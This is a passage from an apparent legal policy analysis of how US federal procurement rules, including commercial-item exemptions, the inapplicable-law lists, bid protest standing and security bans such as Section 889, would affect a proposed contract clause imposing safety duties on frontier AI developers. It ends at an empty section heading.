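A commercial solutions opening is another way to reach the same result. The department publishes a general description of what it needs, companies propose solutions, and reviewers select among them. Until December 2025, 10 U.S.C. 3458 limited these openings to "innovative" products and services and required a senior official's written determination for agreements above $100 million. The U.S. Code's *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services* page and the amendment notes in its *Title 10, Armed Forces*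 show that the 2026 act removed both restrictions, although the section's heading still contains the word "innovative". A commentary in Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) called the change a "notable expansion".

The statute requires the department to treat any product or service it buys through an opening as commercial. The agreement must be fixed-price, and the department must notify Congress within 45 days of an award above $100 million. The department can then award a production contract, with or without competition, or a production agreement under the OT statute. An opening could therefore lead to a contract under Part 12 or to an agreement outside the FAR, so a safety clause written for only one of them could apply to the first purchase but not to the larger one that follows.

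Under a separate exception in 41 U.S.C. 1903, agencies may also use commercial procedures to buy supplies or services that will help defend against, or recover from, a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. A model bought to find weaknesses in military networks could qualify, even if it had no commercial equivalent.

### How one determination carries over to later purchases

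Once the Defense Department has bought a product under Part 12, the next contracting officer usually has to treat it as commercial too. Under 10 U.S.C. 3456, *Commercial product and commercial service determinations by Department of Defense*, the earlier contract serves as a determination that the product is commercial for later purchases, "including when subject to minor modifications", a phrase Congress added in December 2024. If the department has already bought the standard Claude as a commercial product, it might therefore have to accept Claude Gov as commercial, as long as the retraining was minor.

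A contracting officer who disagrees with the earlier decision must ask the head of the contracting activity, a senior official, to review it. Under the deviation, that official has 30 days to confirm the decision or explain in writing why Part 12 is wrong for the item. Without a written determination, the statute bars the department from spending its funds to buy the same item under FAR Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts. An officer who wanted to use Part 15 to include the sample clause would need that official's support before starting.

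This carry-over applies only to determinations that a defense contracting officer issued or approved, so a GSA determination doesn't bind the department. The deviation also excludes items that the department treated as commercial only under the special authorities for nontraditional contractors, commercial solutions openings or attack response. Those purchases required no finding that the item was commercial, so there is no determination to carry over. The same should be true of the 2025 prototype agreements, since they did not use Part 12 procedures. MeriTalk reported that CDAO described a "commercial-first approach" when it announced those awards, but the phrase referred to a buying strategy and did not affect the products' legal status.

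The 2026 act favors commercial buying more strongly. According to Briefing Papers, it requires a formal process for finding that no suitable commercial product or service is available. Before using noncommercial procedures, the program manager must explain the decision in a memorandum signed by a more senior acquisition executive. The act also directs the department to review its approach to commercial buying, including ways to make more commercial determinations by applying the definitions broadly.

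### Who can challenge the decision

Companies can contest these decisions by filing a bid protest, a formal challenge to how an agency runs a competition, with GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims. GAO gives agencies wide discretion over whether something is commercial and overturns only unreasonable decisions. In *Aalco Forwarding* (1997), for example, it accepted the military's decision to treat moving service members' household goods as a commercial service. Given this deference, GAO would probably uphold a well-documented finding that a model's retraining was minor, though it might equally uphold a careful finding that it was not.

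Agencies have less freedom to ignore commercial products. *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018) concerned the preference for them, which is now in 10 U.S.C. 3453 for the Defense Department. The Army wanted a contractor to develop a new data platform for its battlefield intelligence system. Palantir, which already sold a data platform, argued that the Army had not properly considered whether an existing product could do the job. GAO rejected Palantir's protest in 2016, but the Court of Federal Claims ruled for the company that year and barred the Army from awarding a contract until it complied with the law.

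The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed in 2018. The Army had done market research but had not rationally used the results to determine whether commercial products, as sold or modified, could meet its needs. An agency that asked for a custom-built model so that it could impose the sample clause would risk the same kind of protest. It could still win if it showed that no commercial model met its needs, but wanting a contract term that commercial rules discourage probably would not be enough.

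Palantir could sue because it could have bid, but Percipient.ai, a company with a commercial computer-vision product, could not bid on the contract it challenged. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had combined computer vision with a large data repository in one procurement called SAFFIRE, and Percipient could not supply the repository. CACI, a defense contractor, won the contract in January 2021 and was required to use commercial products as far as practicable. Percipient spent much of the next two years trying to get the agency and CACI to evaluate its software properly. It sued in January 2023, arguing that the agency had violated the preference for commercial products.

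A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit let the case go ahead in 2024, but the full court set that ruling aside that November in *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (2024). The full court's final decision, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025), held that only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract can bring such a protest. The vote was 7–4, according to Wiley's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc* (2025). The majority relied partly on the fact that Congress had considered letting subcontractors protest when it wrote earlier procurement laws and had decided against it.

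According to LexBlog, the four dissenters would have let any party with an interest in an alleged violation of procurement law bring a case to the court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*). No court decided whether the agency had broken the law. The trial court had dismissed the case because a 1994 statute bars most protests over individual orders under standing contracts, and the full appeals court did not address that bar.

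A frontier developer that sells through an integrator would be in much the same position as Percipient. If the integrator's contract required a custom model with the sample clause attached, the developer could not use a protest to insist on its ordinary commercial product unless it was also a realistic bidder for the main contract.

Hardly anyone can make the opposite complaint, that an agency was too quick to call a modified model commercial. A safety organization cannot protest because it does not bid. A rival developer could protest if it lost a competition for a commercial product to a heavily retrained model, but if it sold its own government version, it would have little reason to seek a ruling that narrowed the definition of "commercial product."

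## Which procurement laws do not apply to commercial products?

The FAR lists the procurement laws that do not apply to commercial purchases. 41 U.S.C. 1905 to 1907 set the rules for compiling these lists, and the Defense Department also has its own statute, 10 U.S.C. 3452.

### How a law gets onto the list

The main list comes from section 1906, which began as section 8003 of the 1994 streamlining act, according to CustomsMobile's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*. Under the text of section 1906 on FindLaw, the FAR Council has to answer four questions about a new law:

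1. Is it a procurement law? The council determines whether the law sets policies, procedures, requirements or restrictions for federal purchasing. A law that put safety duties on every frontier developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, would probably not count, so section 1906 would not exempt anyone from it.
2. Does an exception apply? The council may not list a law that provides for criminal or civil penalties. It also may not list a law that refers specifically to section 1906 and states that it applies to commercial contracts anyway.
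3. Is there a good reason to apply the law to commercial contracts? If neither exception applies, the council must list the law unless it determines in writing that exempting these contracts would not be in the government's best interest.
4. Is there a good reason to apply it to commercial subcontracts? The council uses the same test, but this is a separate decision with its own written determination.

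For contracts, the procedure covers laws enacted after October 13, 1994, the day the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act became law. The rule for subcontracts has no cutoff date. Section 1906 doesn't define the government's "best interest", which leaves the FAR Council a lot of discretion. The council usually announces its decision in the Federal Register notice for the rule that implements the new law.

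Section 1906 does not exempt commercial purchases from a law until the council lists that law, even if the council should already have done so. This may make little practical difference, since the law's duties would usually still need a contract clause to take effect.

If a procurement law is missing from the list and the council has made no written determination about it, any person can petition the OFPP administrator to add it. The administrator must do so unless the council makes the determination within 60 days after the petition arrives. A developer or trade association could use this procedure to escape a safety law. A safety organization has no similar petition for removing a law from the list, but it could argue that the council listed the law wrongly, since the exemption covers only laws "properly included".

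A determination that a safety law applies to commercial purchases might also not last. In section 839(a) of the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress told the FAR Council to review its past decisions not to exempt commercial purchases, and to propose exemptions unless it found a specific reason not to. The council plans to use that provision to review which clauses apply to commercial purchases.

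### The related lists

Four other lists work alongside the one for commercial contracts. A law can escape one of them and still be on another.

| Statute | Purchases covered | Who decides | What a new law must name to override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 1905 | Contracts and subcontracts up to the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000 | FAR Council | Section 1905 |
| 41 U.S.C. 1906(b) | Contracts for commercial products and services | FAR Council | Section 1906 |
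| 41 U.S.C. 1906(c) | Subcontracts for commercial products and services | FAR Council | Section 1906 |
| 41 U.S.C. 1907 | Contracts for COTS items | OFPP administrator | Section 1907 |
| 10 U.S.C. 3452 | Defense-specific clauses in commercial contracts and subcontracts | Defense Department | Section 3452 |

The list for small purchases has the same petition procedure and 60-day limit as section 1906, according to GovInfo's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*. The small-purchase list could matter when a small agency buys a few subscriptions directly from a vendor.

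Laws on the commercial lists also do not apply to COTS items, and section 1907 adds further exemptions. These exemptions cover laws that impose "Federal Government-unique" requirements on COTS suppliers, according to FindLaw's *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercially available off-the-shelf items*. The OFPP administrator must list such a law unless the administrator determines in writing that an exemption would be against the government's interest. The procedure again excludes laws with penalties. Section 1907 also leaves certain small-business and bid-protest rules in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1907*.

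Part (b) of the sample clause, which gives government testers access before release, would almost certainly count as unique to the government. Part (a) is less clear. Several developers publish safety frameworks without a federal contract requiring it, but a contractual duty to follow one would still be unusual. The COTS list would rarely be decisive, because hosted access to a model is probably a service and therefore not a COTS item.

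Congress ordered the COTS list in 1996, and the council published its final rule thirteen years later in the Federal Register (2009). The regulations that determine where a safety law applies could take similarly long.

### What is on the lists

The codified lists are in Subpart 12.5 of the FAR. Section 12.503 exempts commercial contracts from ten laws completely and from parts of four others. The ten include the Drug-Free Workplace Act, a policy on personal conflicts of interest among contractors' employees, and a law on notices about change orders in construction. The section also lists three laws that apply in modified form, including the cost accounting standards.

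One of the exempted laws gives GAO access to contractors' employees. It is a fairly close precedent for part (b) of the sample clause, which would also let government staff look inside a supplier's business. On the COTS list, at 12.505, the nearest precedent for part (a) is a requirement that contractors have a compliance plan against human trafficking and certify it. COTS suppliers are exempt from this requirement, though other anti-trafficking rules still apply to them. The administrator could likewise exempt COTS suppliers from the safety framework but still require them to report incidents.

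The lists are shorter than the default rule might suggest. Of the fourteen laws that 12.503 exempts in whole or in part, only about six date from after October 1994. Congress has passed many more than six procurement laws since then, so the council must often have decided that a law should apply to commercial purchases, or Congress must have decided for it. A safety law that does not say whether it covers commercial products would therefore have some chance of applying to them, but its supporters would have to persuade the council.

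The overhaul has mostly moved the lists rather than changed their contents. The codified FAR still had *Subpart 12.5* after the update that took effect on March 13, 2026, but the deviation text of Part 12 has no such subpart. Instead, section 12.001(e) of that text, on the *FAR Overhaul* page, refers readers to a government web page called *Inapplicable Laws*. That page has the same fourteen entries for contracts, thirteen for subcontracts and four for COTS items, but it omits the laws that the codified text lists as modified. The deviation text covers one of those laws, the cost accounting standards, in a separate section.

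Moving the lists to a web page could cause a legal problem later. Section 1906 requires the FAR itself to include the lists, and the codified text currently does. If the final rule for Part 12 replaced them with a link, someone could argue that a law named only on a web page isn't on a list in the FAR and so still applies. The government would presumably answer that the FAR includes the page by referring to it. Officials can also edit a web page much more easily than a regulation, so a new exemption might attract less notice. For a significant change, though, the council would probably still have to publish the decision and take comments under 41 U.S.C. 1707.

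### Subcontracts, affiliates and resellers

Another company often signs the contract instead of the developer, so whether a safety law reaches the developer could depend on the subcontract list. If the council determined in writing that the sample clause should apply to commercial contracts, but made no such determination for subcontracts, an integrator would have to accept the clause while the developer that supplied its model would not. The integrator could promise to report incidents it knew about, but it couldn't give testers access to the developer's unreleased model.

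Under section 1906, a "subcontract" includes a transfer between divisions, subsidiaries or affiliates of the same contractor. When Google's public-sector company sells Gemini to an agency, its internal arrangement for getting the model from Google could therefore count as a subcontract. A safety law on the list of laws that don't apply to subcontracts might then bind the sales company but not the part of Google that trains and tests the model. The sample clause could avoid this by defining "developer" to include the contractor's affiliates and making the contractor responsible for their compliance.

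Some supply agreements do not count as subcontracts. In 2017, Congress amended section 1906 to exclude agreements for commodities that a contractor will use for several government and other customers and can't tie to a particular contract. It is uncertain whether bulk access to an AI model is a "commodity". The defense statute is clearer because it excludes agreements for "products or services". Under that statute, an integrator that buys tokens through one general agreement and uses them for all its customers might have no subcontract with the developer. A duty to flow the clause down to subcontracts could then fail to reach the developer.

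A safety law is more likely to apply to subcontracts under a reseller. Section 1906 does not let the council waive a law for a subcontract when the main contractor is reselling another company's commercial product "without adding value". *Subpart 12.5* says this limit is meant to stop companies from setting up unusual arrangements solely for government sales. The limit could apply to a OneGov reseller that only processes orders and invoices.

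But this rule protects laws that already cover subcontracts. It doesn't create a duty to flow a clause down or restore a clause that the council has exempted from the reseller's own contract. A silent safety law could formally apply to the developer's agreement with the reseller even though neither contract contained a clause putting it into effect. Resellers could also argue that they add value through training or technical support, and Section 1906 doesn't specify how much value they would have to add.

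### The Defense Department's separate list

The Defense Department's commercial contracts are exempt from every law properly listed under sections 1906 and 1907, so a government-wide safety law on those lists would not apply to them either. Different rules govern clauses that apply only to the Defense Department, and Congress has changed those rules twice.

The defense statute was originally 10 U.S.C. 2375. Its older text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2375*, mostly adopted the FAR's list. In December 2016 Congress added a procedure requiring the department to list defense-specific laws and clauses as inapplicable unless a senior official decided otherwise. Congress later renumbered the statute as section 3452.

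The codified DFARS list in *Applicability of certain laws to Executive agency contracts* exempts commercial contracts from nine defense laws or groups of laws. One requires companies to disclose employees who work on defense contracts in China, and another requires them to identify their suppliers. Both impose disclosure duties, as does the incident-reporting requirement in part (c) of the sample clause.

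The defense authorization act for 2026 reversed the approach. Under the current text in PolicyRisk's *Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement of Commercial Products*, the DFARS must list the defense-specific clause requirements that "may be applied" to commercial contracts, with similar lists for commercial subcontracts and COTS items. This most naturally means that the department may not use unlisted defense-specific clauses, although section 3452 doesn't say so outright.

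The lists for commercial contracts and subcontracts must include clauses that implement a few named laws, two of which restrict Chinese suppliers. They must also include clauses for chapter 385 of title 10, as CustomsMobile's *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products* shows, and for any statute that expressly overrides section 3452. Unlike section 1906, the current text of section 3452 has no exception for laws with criminal or civil penalties. If Congress passed a defense-only version of the sample clause with a large fine, the fine alone would not guarantee the clause a place on the lists.

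Under the new approach, clauses on the list can come from executive orders or acquisition policies as well as laws, so the department could apparently add the sample safety clause on its own initiative. Under the 2016 act, however, the department should, as far as practicable, require a clause in commercial contracts only if a law or executive order calls for it or it is consistent with standard commercial practice. The safety clause would have difficulty meeting the commercial-practice condition.

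The 2026 act also limits which clauses the department can require contractors to pass down to commercial subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*. Even a clause that the department could lawfully put in Palantir's contract might therefore not apply to the company whose model Palantir was using.

It is unclear how far the department has carried out the change. The tables in the Department of War's Part 12 deviation resemble the new kind of list, but the memorandum introducing them says it implements two executive orders and OMB's instructions, and does not mention the 2026 act. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that some of the act's provisions will take effect only after the government amends its regulations, which can take two to four years or longer.

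### Putting the sample clause through the lists

If Congress passed a law telling the FAR Council to include the sample clause in contracts for frontier models, the outcome would depend heavily on a few words of its text.

**A silent statute.** In this version, the law doesn't mention commercial products and provides no penalties. The council would almost certainly consider it a procurement law, since it works only through contracts. The council would then have to list the law as inapplicable to commercial contracts unless it made the written determination. If it listed the law, the clause would not appear in the Part 12 tables, and an agency ordering ChatGPT from the Schedule would not include it. The duties would apply only to models bought under the FAR's noncommercial rules, which might mean a few custom systems or none.

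Supporters would have a good argument for a determination. Nearly all frontier models are commercial or can be treated as commercial, so an exemption would leave the law with very little to regulate, which Congress presumably did not intend. Developers would answer that Congress knew about the default and could have overridden it in one sentence. The council could reasonably accept either argument. It would also need to make a second determination to apply the law to subcontracts, and the OFPP administrator would have to make another for COTS items.

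If Congress added a civil penalty for developers that fail to report a serious safety incident, the penalty exception would keep the law off the lists of laws that don't apply to commercial products, without any finding by the council. The exception would also apply under sections 1905 and 1907, so the clause could reach small purchases and COTS items too. The law itself would have to include the penalty, because an agency's ordinary right to terminate a contract probably wouldn't count as one.

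The exception applies to "a provision of law", which may be less than the whole act. If the fine covered only part (c), the council might treat parts (a) and (b) as separate provisions and list them. The Anti-Kickback Act is divided in a similar way. It punishes kickbacks with criminal and civil penalties, but *Subpart 12.5* exempts commercial contracts from the act's requirement for a contract clause. Congress made that division itself, so the example doesn't prove that the council could divide a safety law the same way. A drafter could avoid the question by penalizing a violation of any of the three duties.

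A penalty would also require some agency to investigate violations and impose the fine, and it would give developers more reason to oppose the bill. If Congress only wanted a contract term, a penalty would be a burdensome way to get around section 1906.

**A statute that names section 1906.** The simplest solution is for Congress to override the lists directly. Mentioning section 1906 is not enough by itself, because the law must also state that it applies to commercial contracts despite that section. Naming only section 1906 would leave the lists for small purchases and COTS items in place. A bill could cover all of them with a sentence such as this:

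> Notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, this section applies to contracts and subcontracts of any value for commercial products, commercial services and commercially available off-the-shelf items.

The reference to section 3452 matters most if the Defense Department puts the duties into its own clause. The word "subcontracts" can lift section 1906's exemption for subcontracts, but it does not require anyone to put the clause in them, so the bill should also tell the council to include a flowdown that reaches the model's developer. Even then, contracting officers would have no standard clause until the council wrote one or agencies adopted one by deviation.

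If Congress wrote only that the duties applied to "all contracts, including those for commercial products", the result would be less certain. That wording doesn't meet the test in section 1906 because it doesn't mention that section. But the Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that an earlier Congress cannot bind a later one to a particular form of words, so a court could decide that the new law applied because its meaning was plain. Before such a ruling, the developer might get several years of contracts without the clause.

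The lists in sections 1905 to 1907 cover only provisions of law, so this procedure does not apply if the sample clause is based on an executive order or agency policy rather than a statute. An executive order could still put the clause into commercial contracts, as earlier orders added other requirements through the old checklist clause. A clause based only on agency policy would have to satisfy the separate rule that limits commercial contracts to terms consistent with customary commercial practice.

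## Which restrictions did Congress extend to commercial products?

Since 2017, Congress has barred agencies from buying several technologies that it considers security risks, including Kaspersky's antivirus software, Huawei's telecoms equipment and chips from three Chinese manufacturers. These laws don't mention commercial products, so commercial purchases would have been exempt by default. The FAR Council has extended four of the laws to commercial purchases by making the written determination that 41 U.S.C. 1906 requires, and says it will do the same for the chip ban.

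Rules that require a company to meet a standard, as the sample clause would, have applied to commercial products less consistently. A 2008 law on contractor ethics covers commercial purchases because Congress named them in the text. Section 508, on accessibility, puts its main duty on the agency rather than the seller. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification excludes contracts solely for COTS items.

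### How the bans reached commercial purchases

Federal Register's *Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2019) says that buying the company's products carried "an unacceptable level of risk for the Government", and that their availability to the public did not reduce that risk. The council's notices for Huawei equipment, TikTok and supply-chain exclusion orders repeat this argument almost word for word. The council could adapt it to a safety law fairly easily, since a model that helps attackers is just as dangerous when anyone can buy it. But the notices mostly concern risks to the government and its systems, while the sample clause is also meant to protect everyone else.

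The council also applied the bans to commercial products because each ban forbids agencies to buy something, and an agency that didn't ask its commercial suppliers about banned parts could break the law without knowing it. For this reason to apply to AI safety, Congress would have to do more than tell the council to write a safety clause. It could word the law as a ban, so that no agency may buy a frontier model unless its developer publishes and follows a safety framework. The council would still need to make a determination, because it treats even a direct ban on agency purchases as inapplicable to commercial purchases until it does so.

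The table compares the bans with the rules that set standards. It describes the codified text for everything except the chip ban, which is still a proposal.

| Restriction | Why it covers commercial purchases | COTS items? | Subcontractors? | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban | FAR Council determination | Yes | Yes | Supply none; report any it finds |
| Section 889, Part A | FAR Council determination | Yes | Yes | State whether it will supply banned equipment; report any it finds |
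| Section 889, Part B | FAR Council determination | Yes | No | Check its own use of banned equipment and state the result |
| TikTok ban | FAR Council determination | Yes | Yes | Keep the app off devices used for the contract |
| Supply-chain exclusion orders | FAR Council determination | Yes | Yes | Check for new orders every three months; report violations |
| Section 5949 chip ban (proposed) | Determination planned | Yes | Yes, for electronic products and services | Investigate its supply chain, certify and report |
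| Contractor ethics rule | The statute names commercial items | Yes | Yes, on larger subcontracts | Adopt a written code; disclose certain crimes |
| Section 508 | The agency must buy accessible technology | Yes | Depends on the contract | Meet the accessibility standard in the contract |
| Defense cybersecurity certification | DFARS clause | Not if the contract is solely for COTS items | Yes, except for COTS items | Maintain an assessed level of security |

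The bans on named products were the quickest to put into effect. Congress passed the Kaspersky ban in December 2017, and the FAR Council issued a rule the following June. One commenter asked for a list of covered products, but the agencies refused because products and corporate ownership change too often for a regulation to keep up. A list of "frontier models" would go out of date for the same reasons.

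The TikTok ban took about five months to go from statute to acquisition rule. Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04* (2023) applies the ban to employee-owned phones used for contract work. Contractors don't have to search their supply chains or report anything, and the council expected most of them to already have tools for blocking unwanted apps.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 instead gives officials a standing power to order the exclusion of a company or product. The contract clause requires contractors to check for new orders on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. Under the interim rule in Federal Register (2023), a contractor that finds it has supplied or used something covered by an order must report it within three business days and, within another ten, explain what it has done about the problem. The council estimated the cost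 to the public at around $106 million a year.

That rule appeared almost five years after the act, and the first public order followed nearly two years later. The order excludes Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from contracts involving the intelligence community and certain classified systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* reports that GSA also removed the company's products from its online catalog, GSA Advantage, so the order's practical effect went beyond those contracts.

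A safety clause could also stay fixed while referring to a list that changes. For example, the clause would require developers to test "listed models", and an agency would update the list without amending the FAR or each contract. Developers might reasonably worry about how officials would use this power, especially after the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Section 889 and a company's own conduct

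Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act covers telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it is used for security purposes such as guarding government buildings. Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying a system that uses this equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2019) explains that every bidder must state whether it will supply any of this equipment.

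Part B took effect a year later and covers what the contractor uses rather than what it sells. An agency may not sign a contract with a company that relies on the banned equipment in any of its systems, even if it does so only for work unrelated to the government. This makes Part B the ban most like the sample clause, which also covers how a developer behaves toward its other customers.

But Part B doesn't flow down to subcontractors. According to the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020), the statute bars agencies from contracting with an "entity" that uses the equipment, and an agency contracts only with the main contractor. The rule also applies only to the company that signs, though the council said in 2020 that it was considering extending it to that company's US affiliates, parents and subsidiaries.

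A safety law modeled on Part B would therefore miss many developers. Carahsoft could truthfully say that it trains no frontier models and has broken no safety framework, and Google's public-sector company might be able to say the same. To avoid this, Congress would have to make the purchase depend on the conduct of the model's developer, no matter who signs the contract.

It is also easy for a company to report that it complies with Part B. The company must make a "reasonable inquiry" before answering, but this means looking for information it already has and doesn't require an internal or outside audit. A false answer is a breach of contract and can lead to termination. Agency heads could grant one-time waivers until August 2022 if the company disclosed where it used the equipment and planned to phase it out. The Director of National Intelligence can also grant waivers, and the statute sets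 no end date for those.

Even so, the council put the public cost at no less than $12 billion in the first year. About $11 billion of that was for 102,792 contractors each making 378 statements a year, at three hours per statement and $94.76 an hour. The council called its estimates very uncertain and expected the cost to fall once companies could answer annually instead of with every bid. It had no reliable figure for the cost of investigating or replacing equipment.

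The sample clause would involve far fewer companies if agencies used it only when buying frontier models. If they asked every software vendor whether its product contained a frontier model, the paperwork could grow as it did under Section 889.

### The semiconductor ban

Section 5949 of the 2023 defense authorization act takes effect on December 23, 2027. It covers chips from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and their affiliates, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026). The government can add other companies connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but had not done so by February 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026).

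Section 5949 does not mention commercial purchases, so the council must decide which to cover. According to the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), the council plans to apply the ban to all commercial products but to only two kinds of commercial services, information technology and telecommunications. It left out services such as hotel accommodation, where it thought the risk was very low and the government was a small part of the market.

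The council could use the same approach to apply a safety law to AI services but not to other commercial services. The chip ban itself may reach frontier models, since hosted access to a model is probably a commercial IT service. A developer or cloud company might then have to find out which chips are in the equipment that runs the service.

Bidders would have to investigate their products, asking suppliers where public information was not enough, and certify that they were not offering banned chips. The FAR allows a new certification only if a statute specifically requires it or the OFPP administrator approves it. Section 5949 requires one, so the council doesn't need the administrator's approval. The sample clause contains no certification, but if Congress wanted developers to certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, it would be safer to put that requirement in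 the statute.

The reporting deadline is also relevant to part (c) of the sample clause. Section 5949 gives contractors up to 60 days to report a banned chip in a critical system, but the council proposed a 72-hour deadline for any banned chip, whether or not an exception applied. It compared this with the reporting deadlines for Section 889 (one business day), Kaspersky products (three business days) and defense cyber incidents (72 hours).

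Congress paired the duty to report with some protection from liability. A company that promptly reports banned chips in products someone else made can't be held civilly liable or declared unfit for government contracts because of the report. For products it made itself, the company gets this protection only if it also makes a documented effort to find and remove the chips. The sample clause has no such protection, so a developer might define "serious safety incident" narrowly to avoid reporting evidence against itself.

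One part of Section 5949 requires certain companies in the chip supply chain to tell their non-federal customers when a product contains a banned chip. The proposed clause would put this duty into government contracts, and the council counted the protection of private customers among the rule's benefits. This is a useful precedent for part (a), because the company would have to disclose information to the public as a condition of selling to the government.

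The council estimated that the rule would cost the public and the government about $1.9 billion over ten years. Commercial products and services with no alternative source would have until December 2028 to comply. Comments closed in April 2026. The proposal would add the ban to clause 52.212-5, the old checklist for commercial contracts, which the deviation text has already dropped. The council will probably have to rewrite this part, especially since its later proposal for Part 40 would combine the supply-chain rules, as Inside Government Contracts reports.

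### Rules that require a company to meet a standard

The contractor ethics rule closely matches parts (a) and (c) of the sample clause, and Congress extended its reporting requirements to commercial purchases. In 2007 the FAR Council began requiring contractors to have a written code of business ethics, but exempted commercial contracts and contracts performed entirely overseas. Congress responded in 2008 with the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which required the council to make contractors report certain crimes and overpayments, and explicitly included contracts for commercial items.

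The act did not refer to the statute that is now section 1906, so it didn't meet the formal test for overriding the exemption, but the council covered commercial contracts anyway. Under the codified clause, FAR 52.203-13, a company with a large enough contract must adopt a written code and tell the agency's inspector general when it has credible evidence of certain crimes or False Claims Act violations connected with the contract. Commercial contractors don't have to set up the training program and internal controls that the clause requires of other large companies. The council could treat a safety law the same way, requiring commercial developers to publish a framework but exempting them from the checks that would show whether they followed it.

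The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) goes further in checking compliance. The Defense Department began phasing it into contracts in November 2025. A contractor that keeps sensitive government information on its own systems must reach one of three security levels. Contractors can assess themselves at the lowest level, but accredited outside assessors check many companies at the second, and government assessors check those at the third.

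The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers commercial contracts but not those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items, and contractors don't have to require it of their COTS suppliers. The exemption makes some sense, since a company that sells the same product to everyone may never see the department's information. Hosted AI is different because users' prompts and documents pass through the provider's servers. Hosted AI probably wouldn't qualify as a COTS item, though agencies generally vet cloud services through a separate program, FedRAMP.

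Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act is the closest precedent for a positive standard that applies across ordinary commercial technology. Congress strengthened it in 1998 to require federal agencies to make the information technology they buy, build or use accessible to people with disabilities, unless this would be an undue burden. The Access Board, a federal agency, writes the technical standards. Agencies must follow them when they buy COTS software, but not when they buy national security systems, so many models on classified networks would be exempt.

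The duty falls on the agency. A company can legally offer software that blind employees can't use, but an agency that buys it may be breaking the law, and a person with a disability can file a complaint against the agency or sue it. The FAR has no standard accessibility clause. The agency writes the standard into its requirements, and the seller must meet it like any other specification. This could be a good model for part (a), because a duty to buy only from developers with an adequate safety framework would work even if the FAR Council never wrote a clause.

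If no commercial product fully meets the accessibility standard, the agency buys the one that meets it best. The same rule for AI would let agencies keep buying when no developer fully met the standard, and would give developers some reason to do better than their rivals. It could also let the whole industry stay below the standard for years.

Compliance with Section 508 has been poor. The Justice Department is supposed to report on it every two years, but it published no reports between 2012 and 2023. GSA's first government-wide assessment, for fiscal year 2023, found compliance well below expectations. Under a third of the heavily used web pages, documents and videos that agencies tested fully met the standard. Agencies made much of this material themselves, so the results don't show how accessible commercial products were. To judge commercial products, agencies often rely on vendors' own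 reports. AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, and an agency with no one able to evaluate them might accept almost any framework.

### The AI provisions of the 2026 defense act

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, excerpted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for protecting AI systems from theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats. The secretary must then amend the DFARS, or take "other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of national security systems, and the framework should prioritize the most capable AI.

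The text is broad enough to include commercial models. It covers any AI system the department acquires, along with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), source code and training data. The secretary must also consider the security risks of using commercial software, which suggests that Congress expected the framework to apply to at least some commercial software.

But Section 1513 does not expressly override the commercial exemptions, and it has no penalties. The department can add a Section 1513 clause to the new DFARS list of clauses allowed in commercial contracts, but the text does not clearly require it to. Subcontracts have their own list, as HKA's *Government Contracts* explains, so the clause could cover Google's direct sales but not a model that Google supplies through an integrator.

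The definition of a "covered entity" makes that gap more likely. A covered entity must have a contract "or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI. OpenAI meets this test under its prototype agreement. A reseller that only handles orders does not, and the developer behind it may have no agreement with the department. An integrator would be covered, but it could not secure weights that stay on the developer's servers. To have those weights secured, the department would need the clause to flow down to the developer. According to Wiley, Section 1824 of the act lets the department require this of commercial subcontractors only if the clause is on the new list.

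Neither the framework nor the DFARS change has a deadline. The department only had to update Congress by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, which notes that CMMC took years to finalize after Congress addressed it in the 2020 act. Under Section 1513, the new framework should extend existing ones such as CMMC where feasible, so the department might also carry over the COTS exemption, although the section doesn't require this. The department must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and developers could cite this when arguing against strict rules.

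The other AI provisions do less to regulate developers. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) says the section calls for a department-wide policy on AI security. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes Section 1532 as a ban on certain Chinese and Russian AI that names DeepSeek, which makes it another exclusion law. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models across the department. This team could do the testing under part (b) of the sample clause, but setting it up doesn't oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

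### How far the precedents support the sample clause

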